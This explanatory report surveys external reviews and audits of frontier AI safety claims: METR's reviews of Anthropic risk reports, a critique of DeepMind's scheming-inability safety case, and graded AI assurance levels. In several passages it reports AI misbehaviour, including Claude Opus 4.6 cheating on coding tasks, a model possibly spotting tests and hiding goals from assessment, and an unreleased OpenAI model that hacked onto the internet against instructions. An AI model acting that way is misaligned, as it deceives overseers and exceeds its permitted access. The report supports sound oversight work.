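Anthropic used a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more critical than the pilot. METR saw a draft of the internal review and Anthropic's full report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. It asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and it also used its own measurements of the model.

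Anthropic said that its alignment assessment had found no dangerous, coherent goals in Opus 4.6, and METR agreed. Anthropic also said that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, so it was uncertain about this second claim, which needs different evidence from the first. The assessment had also missed some less serious misbehaviour. METR, for instance, found 19 runs of its own software tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the conditions and the methods for detecting cheating differed. An assessment that missed one kind of bad behaviour could have missed others, even though cheating on a coding task is very different from plotting sabotage.

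METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mostly on a small staff survey, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

Anthropic's answers settled some points. The company had scanned its training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) for any that rewarded seeking power. After learning more about the scan, METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor, even though the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and Anthropic had given those only a basic manual check. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than its published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability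 but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, which let METR drop two significant and six minor problems. One of the significant problems was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as almost the only possible source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training could plausibly produce them. After the revision, METR fully agreed with Anthropic's claim that its training methods were unlikely to create such goals. METR was still uncertain whether the model could hide them, and both of its main objections remained because resolving them required new experiments rather than better wording.

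METR published the review on 12 March, after the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because those weeks had passed without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer working before release would not have had.

### Automated research and development

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the clearest example of a developer reaching a sound conclusion without a sound argument for it. The section covers whether a model could automate research in AI or another field and so speed up dangerous progress. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Because the model had already reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's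 autonomy tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, some results from monitoring the pace of AI progress, and an internal review. It found a serious flaw from little more than the questions. The most reassuring answer was that the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with "unlikely" defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR also thought the wording might steer people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic stated at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and a table heading mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see" soon.

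Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Three thought the model would probably reach that level and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only with employees who had given the more worrying answers, any change of mind was also likely to make the result more reassuring. METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

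Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the reasoning. First, AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for example if it ran every experiment while people still chose the overall direction. Second, Anthropic assumed that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did so in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly.

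METR found the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate but agreed with the report's conclusion. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a key field. If METR had been limited to the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It said that in that case it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical.

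METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. It also recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. The review began on 6 March and took about two months. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the company's argument nor METR's review covered.

### Redactions and second versions

Anthropic cuts some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would ask all reviewers with access to the full text to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

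METR judges Anthropic's redactions by four criteria. It describes their general nature and extent, and considers whether it agrees with Anthropic's public reasons for them. It weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. It also checks whether the redactions are material, meaning whether any redacted passage is relevant to a point where METR disagrees with the risk report.

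In the pilot, METR found the redactions reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 and how Opus 4 differed from 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public statement that it had shared an estimate of the compute. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic labelled four of its five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR noted that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could publish part of another passage with little downside.

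These criteria apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into a risk report and then removed. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other information it disclosed in private messages. The section on automated research had no redactions, yet Anthropic's argument there relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR could therefore find the redactions reasonable even if the public saw little of what the reviewers saw.

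METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews. One covers the risk report as METR first received it, and the other accounts for changes that Anthropic had made or was expected to make. METR (2026) recommends the first version to readers. A review of only the revised text would leave out the mistakes METR had found, while a review of only the original would criticise passages that no longer appeared in the public report.

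Anthropic could veto either review but did not. METR accepted the veto as part of a pilot and hoped to end it. The only redaction was to the Opus 4.6 review, where METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training. Under its newer, employee-level access, METR no longer needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

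### A review from public evidence

Outsiders can also review a developer's argument without its help. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two premises:

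1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, concentrated on whether they are. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

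They challenged the first premise with cases in which people caused great damage without stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. If one bad change can cause this much damage under ordinary oversight, a model might not need exceptional stealth either.

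How far these examples refute DeepMind's premise depends on the meaning of "severe harm". The safety case does not define the term, so Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold, which includes losses above $1 billion. Only the CrowdStrike case meets it. In other work, DeepMind has reserved the term for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and both CrowdStrike and Knight Capital may fall short of that definition. Both were accidents, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model could do on purpose. Still, they show that DeepMind should have argued for the premise in more detail.

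For the second premise, the reviewers asked how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. A result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A failed stealth test is weak evidence that a model lacks stealth if a stealthy model might also have failed it. The reviewers did not calculate these probabilities, since the inputs would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked stealth or situational awareness in real use.

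Barrett and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research, and they held it to the stricter standard that suits a deployment decision. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and regard its gaps as typical of the field.

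| Review | Private evidence | Verdict | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Agreed that the risk was low | About five months after Opus 4's release |
| METR on Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Agreed, partly because of weeks of safe public use | Weeks after release |
| METR on automated research | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal review | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Months after release |
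| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | None beyond a clarification of the main claim | Found important gaps, gave no estimate of the risk | About ten months after the model card |

METR had private evidence and its own test results, so it could conclude that a risk was low. Barrett and colleagues could say only that DeepMind's published argument did not establish its conclusion, which leaves open whether the model was dangerous. They spent much of their time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of how harm might occur. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. But anyone can check their criticisms against the published safety case, whereas METR's readers have to trust its account of documents they cannot see.

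### What a review can miss

Reviewing a safety argument takes little work compared with what it can reveal. The DeepMind review required about four person-months and no access to the model. METR sent Anthropic the first draft of its Opus 4.6 review two weeks after receiving the risk report. Reviewers could plausibly finish at least one round of review before a release if the developer wrote its argument in time, though Barrett and colleagues leave open how much faster their own process could be.

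Reviewers are much less able to find facts that the developer has not recorded or shared. METR's question about training pressure exposed an error only because Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. When it announced the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

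Honest developers can also lack the relevant facts. A company's statement that it found no worrying incidents is weak evidence if it hardly looked for them, so METR asked Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and to share them with reviewers. For Opus 4.6, METR noted that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, covered only 10% of activity, and recommended raising this to nearly 100%.

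The reviewers of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. METR also had extensive other private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

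METR also found that the public text "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a doubling plausible in the private version. Outsiders could not have discovered that difference by checking the logic of the public text. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended keeping the details of what drives the speedup private, because they are commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate too.

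METR distinguishes this kind of review, in which it criticises the evidence and arguments a developer presents, from what it calls a holistic assessment (which is different from the Forum's holistic review). In a holistic assessment, METR builds its own case for how risky or safe the models are, and may start from different threats. Anthropic's sabotage reports, for instance, did not cover whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so METR's agreement with them has no bearing on that danger.

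METR has since made its own case in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside four companies, and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers of the second report still could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

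## How do levels of assurance run from a limited review to a full audit?

METR spent weeks on Anthropic's internal evidence before it agreed with the company about sabotage, while SecureBio had four business days with Astra. The two results deserve different amounts of confidence, but there is no common label to show readers how much, and the White House pledge does not create one. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but they can decide how deep the work goes. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, according to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the pledge does allow this difference in rigour.

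### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have graded their confidence in their conclusions for decades. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) recognises two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. Its international standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. National bodies publish their own editions, such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

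Levels of assurance differ in how much risk remains that the assessor has approved something materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make that risk acceptably low and gives a positive opinion, for instance that a company prepared its emissions figures correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts more risk, and states the conclusion in a negative form. An online guide by Ciferi gives the wording as "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. The guide describes the work as more than nominal, but mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures make sense together.

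American rules for quarterly accounts also distinguish a review from an audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, describes a review of such accounts as "substantially less in scope than an audit". In a review, the accountant reports only whether they are aware of any material changes the accounts need.

Suppose a retailer's quarterly sales jump by 40%. A reviewer compares the figure with earlier quarters and asks the finance director, who says the company has won a large contract. If that fits the other figures, the reviewer may stop there. An auditor would read the contract, trace the payments to a bank statement, and perhaps write to the customer. These extra checks would probably expose a fake contract, which a reviewer could miss and still honestly sign a clean report.

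Limited assurance is still useful where full checking would be slow or expensive. The accountancy firm MHA notes that the European Union introduced a requirement for limited assurance on companies' sustainability information.

Researchers define "audit" and "assurance" in different ways. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for an examination of what a system produces, which usually happens after deployment and tends to be punitive. It uses "assurance" for a broader, more constructive process that includes auditing and also covers how people built the system. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for the whole examination and "assurance" for the confidence it justifies. A company that announces "independent assurance" has therefore said little about how deep the assessment went.

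### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades for audits of frontier AI companies. The grades differ in how long the auditors have, what they can see, and how much they check for themselves.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
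| Access to models | Outputs, reasoning and word probabilities from several versions, with safety filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems, removable safeguards, samples of training and test logs | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure |
| Access to the company | Written representations, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Full access plus short-notice inspections |
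| Reliance on representations | Heavy | Limited in the areas that auditors sample | Little | Almost none |
| Who may audit | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, not paid by the developer | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

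Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are loose estimates. Automation could lower costs, but auditors might spend more on computing power as the consequences of a mistake grow.

An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system at one point in time, so its conclusion goes out of date quickly. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, spend a limited time attacking the safeguards, read the documents the company provides, and ask key staff who is responsible for what. For much of the rest they accept the company's representations, such as a written statement about how it trained the model. They can expect to catch a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring mismatch between a policy and the company's own paperwork. They are likely to miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a difference between the paperwork and what staff did, and anything the company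 has hidden.

At AAL-2, the auditors use the developer's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather directly. They repeat a sample of the developer's internal tests, investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming, and read release checklists and records of who raised concerns. They also record a statistical signature, a measurable pattern in the model's outputs, to confirm that they examined the same version the developer deployed. These checks can expose carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and rules that staff ignored in the areas the auditors examine. They protect much less against problems in areas nobody sampled, or against a long-running effort to conceal a model.

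The largest practical step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where the auditors start trying to rule out deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. More careful measurement under the same conditions would not have revealed this, because the cars were cleaner while being tested. A dishonest AI developer could similarly show auditors a better-behaved model than the one it uses.

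AAL-3 auditors are present for years and follow major training runs, deployments and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. They look for undisclosed training runs using compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. If something important changes, the certificate is automatically suspended until the auditors have examined the change. An oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself. Such an audit should catch most concealment, but it could fail if someone compromised the monitoring tools, several parties colluded, or a supplier tampered with the chips. Brundage and colleagues accept that a reader who expected the company to exploit any opportunity to cheat would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

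AAL-4 is for readers who have no reason to trust the company being audited. Its methods come partly from arms control, where countries verify each other's promises without relying on trust. Separate teams arrive at short notice, try to fool the verification tools, and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. An entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption could still defeat the audit.

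### One claim at four depths

A developer might make two statements about a new model. The first is that the model had a 38% success rate on a large set of difficult tasks, below the company's 50% threshold for autonomous hacking. The second is that the company followed its release rule, which requires staff to test the final version and a safety committee to see the results before it approves a launch.

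If everything the auditors examined supported the two statements, they could sign something like the following.

| Level | What the auditor could sign | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | In three weeks of testing we found no evidence that the model reaches the threshold, and we saw nothing in the company's documents to suggest that it broke its release rule. | The documents are accurate, the tested version is the released one, and our tests drew out the model's ability. |
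| AAL-2 | We repeated a sample of the company's tests on the released model and got similar results. The records show that the committee saw results for this version before approving it. | The sample is representative, and nobody falsified records or hid another version. |
| AAL-3 | We followed the model from training to release, its results stayed below the threshold, and we observed the committee's decision. We found no undisclosed training run above the agreed size. | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent. |
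| AAL-4 | Our hardware records and inspections support the same conclusions even if the company was trying to deceive us. | Nobody used a method of evasion that the designers of the checks did not know about. |

Suppose the developer's staff had mistakenly tested a checkpoint from three weeks before the end of training, and the committee had approved the launch based on that result. An AAL-1 auditor, who sees only a summary of the tests, could easily miss this and sign off. An AAL-2 auditor opens the test log, sees the wrong version number, and runs the tests on the released model, which scores 42%. The developer was right about the threshold but had broken its release rule.

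The auditor also has to repeat enough tests. If the 42% comes from 200 tasks chosen at random from the full set, the 95% range for the model's true success rate is roughly 35% to 49%, just below the 50% threshold. With 50 tasks, the range would be about 28% to 56%, and the auditor could not responsibly confirm that the model was below the threshold.

A dishonest developer would be harder to catch. It might have trained a stronger version, kept it for internal use and left it out of every record it gave the auditors. An AAL-2 sample might contain no sign of that version. An AAL-3 auditor would have a good chance of noticing a large amount of unexplained computing on the company's chips. If the developer had also altered the software that records this computing, the auditor would need the hardware checks of AAL-4.

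Deeper audits do more to verify the claim about the release rule than the claim about the threshold. A committee's decision leaves records and witnesses, so an auditor with enough access can be fairly sure what happened. The claim about the threshold is that the model lacks an ability, which is hard to prove even with the full weights. The auditors in this example also take the 50% threshold as given at all four levels, so if 30% was already dangerous, every sentence in the table could be true of a dangerous model.

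### Reviews and short tests on the scale

Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report as an AAL-1 audit, though a sufficiency review only partly fits that level. METR saw internal documents of the sort listed under AAL-2, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's representations, which keeps the review at AAL-1 however good the reasoning.

A short pre-release test can provide strong access to the model, which is a weak point of a sufficiency review. SecureBio's access to Astra was close to what AAL-1 calls for. However, its test lasted only four days, well short of the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues consider typical, and it did not examine how OpenAI reached its release decision. On its own, such a test is better understood as one component of an AAL-1 audit. A developer could get near full AAL-1 by combining several such tests with a sufficiency review,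 if someone took responsibility for the overall conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found little beyond AAL-1. Assessments usually covered a model at a single moment, and few examined how the company managed risk. The group recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It suggested that "leading" could mean any company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year.

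Many accountants would hesitate to call AAL-1 an audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not qualify as one in some other fields, and cite AS 1000, the section of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* on an auditor's general responsibilities. In finance, AAL-1 would be closest to a review. Brundage and colleagues include it because it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's assessment of itself, and because almost no assessments would have qualified for a scale that began at AAL-2. The choice does let companies advertise a few weeks of limited checks as an audit. Governments may eventually define the term. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

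### Why the top two levels were out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that large investments might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both dates.

Completeness is the hardest problem, because auditors can check every document they are given and still not know what is missing. Some of the most important actions are also small. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting limits how large a hidden project can be. For example, if a company has 100,000 chips and the auditors can account for 98% of their work over a year, the remainder is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year.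 That rules out a secret project on the scale of the company's largest models but leaves room for a substantial one. Proposals for high assurance therefore also include simpler methods, such as bounties for whistleblowers.

Auditors also need to see secrets without leaking them. Records of how a company trained a model may reveal its most valuable techniques, and sharing the model's weights with more people creates more ways to steal them. A company could vet the auditors and divide the secrets among them, but this works only on a small scale. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about private data without revealing anything else about it. A developer could, in principle, use one to prove that a model passed a check without showing anybody the weights, but the proofs still require too much computation to be practical on a large scale.

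The third obstacle is that a developer can change a system prompt, filter or tool within minutes, and any of these changes can alter what a model will do. An AAL-3 auditor needs equipment that detects such changes as they happen and some agreement about which ones are serious enough to reopen the audit. Financial auditors have established ideas about how large an error must be before it matters, but AI auditors have no equivalent for changes in a model's abilities.

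### Pilots since January 2026

In an August 2026 pilot, two outside evaluators, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the arrangement from Google DeepMind's side. AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, does not plan to become a large auditing firm. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) says its pilots aim to take auditing from "0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

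The test ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Each side submitted its code and encrypted material, and the enclave started only after both had approved what it would run. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks, and Singapore used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the software was trialled in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on public material, including the small and outdated model GPT-2.

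MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes in detail important gaps in the 2026 version. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, which was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and verified the evidence that the enclave was running the approved code, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was the fastest and cheapest of its family and fitted on a single chip. Nobody published its score. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

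The pilot improved secrecy much more than depth. The evaluators still judged the model by its answers, as in an ordinary black-box test, and learned nothing about Google's release decisions. But they could use questions that Google could not have trained on, which makes the result more trustworthy. The same technique could later protect the weights or training records that an AAL-3 auditor would need to examine.

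METR went deeper into companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*, assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment went beyond AAL-1 by covering the companies' internal use of AI. However, the period was short for AAL-2, and METR studied one type of risk rather than auditing each company's safety practices.

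OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November 2026 also have features of AAL-2. According to ITPro, the company offers checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each project needs. Apollo's project will last four months and involve six specialists, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian article in The Geek. OpenAI can restrict access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property. An AAL-3 auditor, who has authority to examine anything, could not accept such restrictions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the projects and the choice of assessors but argues that the projects fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

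Four projects at AAL-2 depth would not necessarily amount to an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI. Each assessor addresses its own question, whereas Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine the specialists' findings and take responsibility for the final conclusion.

### Objections to a single scale

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks that proposals like this one merge two different jobs. One is generating facts, for instance by testing whether a model can write an exploit or whether an intruder can get into a company's network. The other is analysing evidence to decide what it implies about risk. Shlegeris expects that, when the risks are greatest, the company will produce most of the relevant facts and outsiders only a small part. Judging the overall argument would then be several steps removed from producing any one fact, and would require different skills. Shlegeris sees little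 benefit in having, say, the specialists who attack a company's network work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment.

The proposal partly addresses this, because a lead auditor can hire specialists and need not produce every fact. The two jobs also overlap. An auditor who reruns a developer's test produces a new fact to check an old one, and analysis that took the reported score for granted would not have caught the version error in the hacking example. Shlegeris is still right that one grade can hide an imbalance. A report might combine excellent tests with a weak argument about what they mean, or the reverse, and a reader could not tell which from an AAL-2 grade. Auditors could address this by stating separately how well they had checked the facts and how far they had examined the reasoning.

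A common scale also makes companies easier to compare, which Shlegeris sees as having both benefits and drawbacks. Comparison helps put pressure on the companies that do worst. But when an assessor relies on private evidence, a company that expects an unfavourable comparison has more reason to withhold that evidence. This is a serious problem while access is voluntary, but it would matter less if companies had to provide the evidence by law.

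Customers may also mistake an assurance level for a safety rating. The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Readers will probably see high levels alongside good results more often than bad ones. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to cooperate with auditors and have a chance to fix problems before publication, and companies that dislike a result have little reason to advertise the audit. Desai warns that customers might also take a narrow assessment as an endorsement of the whole system.

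Before the crash of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and could switch to a more compliant agency if they disliked the grade. Many packages received the top grade of AAA although they were far from safe. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, uses this example in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* to warn against a plan for government-licensed private verifiers. The example does not fit assurance levels exactly, because AAA was a judgement about the loans, whereas AAL-3 is a judgement about the audit. But a company could still look for the auditor that awards an impressive level for the least work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises a related concern, that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

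Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level and conclusion, with a public summary that the auditor confirms is fair. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors. These measures would make misreading less likely, though a company can advertise a number more easily than a list of exclusions. Separating the level from the conclusion helps when a company refuses to share evidence. Shlegeris mentions that the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, after which some people at Google DeepMind said they found the ratings less credible. With two separate statements, an assessor can report low assurance without guessing that the security is bad. If the refusal had no good justification, Brundage and colleagues would also let the auditor draw a negative conclusion from it.

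The last objection is that audits take too long. An AAL-2 audit takes months, while developers have given some testers only days before a launch. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a full audit could start only when a model was finished, the developer would have to choose between a long delay and a shallow audit, and the model might be outdated by the time the audit was published.

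Much of the work can start earlier. A company's security, release rules and safety culture change slowly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest examining them once or twice a year. For a new model, auditors would then check only whether the company had followed rules they already understood, and automated monitoring would cover later changes. Apollo has proposed that outsiders also assess training by examining intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. MINT Lab reports that Apollo expects this to run alongside training without blocking a release.

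In the hacking example, an auditor could study the release rule, interview the committee and validate the tasks months before launch. The final version would still need testing, because the error was relying on an earlier one, and the developer would have to leave time for those tests in its schedule.

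## What does examining the whole company add to testing one model?

An accurate assessment of a model can still mislead readers about its developer. The developer may be using a more dangerous model internally, or keeping the tested model's weights on a badly protected server. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk from a whole company by one part of it or a simplified picture of it. They warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most visible instead of what is riskiest.

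### Four kinds of abstraction error

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when auditors examine a company's best-known or best-behaved system and take it as typical. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model. They were looking for the answers to a hacking test. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to any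 of these versions. Accurate tests of the public version of Sol could therefore have missed the danger.

*Configuration drift* happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Suppose auditors test a chatbot that cannot browse the internet. A month later, the developer adds a browsing tool and loosens a filter for some customers. The weights are identical, but the product can now do things nobody tested. The same problem can occur on the day of the audit if the developer gives the auditors a version with different settings from the public one.

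The third error comes from *non-compositional safety*, meaning that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks in a chat, but software that runs the same model as an agent could split the attack into dozens of harmless-looking steps and get help with each. Auditors can also overestimate the risk, because strong controls may keep it low even if the model has alarming abilities.

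A *boundary mismatch in security* arises when auditors check the well-protected parts of a company's systems and overlook the unprotected ones. For example, a company may monitor its public interface closely while leaving the servers that store its weights exposed. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the public product's filters, so even an excellent test result for those filters would be irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

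To avoid these errors, they want a lead auditor to examine the company through three "lenses". The first covers its models and the software around them, including systems still in development. The second covers computing hardware and how the company divides it between projects, which can reveal a large model that the company hasn't mentioned. The third, governance, covers who makes decisions, how staff respond to incidents, and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners. Governance also helps an auditor decide how far to trust other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves less trust if its writers had a strong incentive to reach a particular answer.

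Some outsiders already rate whole companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades them in six domains. Anthropic came first in five, partly because it was relatively transparent, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Such ratings put useful pressure on companies to publish more, but they depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they are poorly suited to finding a risky, undisclosed internal model.

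### Third-party compliance reviews

With inside access, an assessor can check whether a company does what it has promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework. Anthropic and another AI company, G42, had already committed to such reviews. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly, so a compliance review differs from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk.

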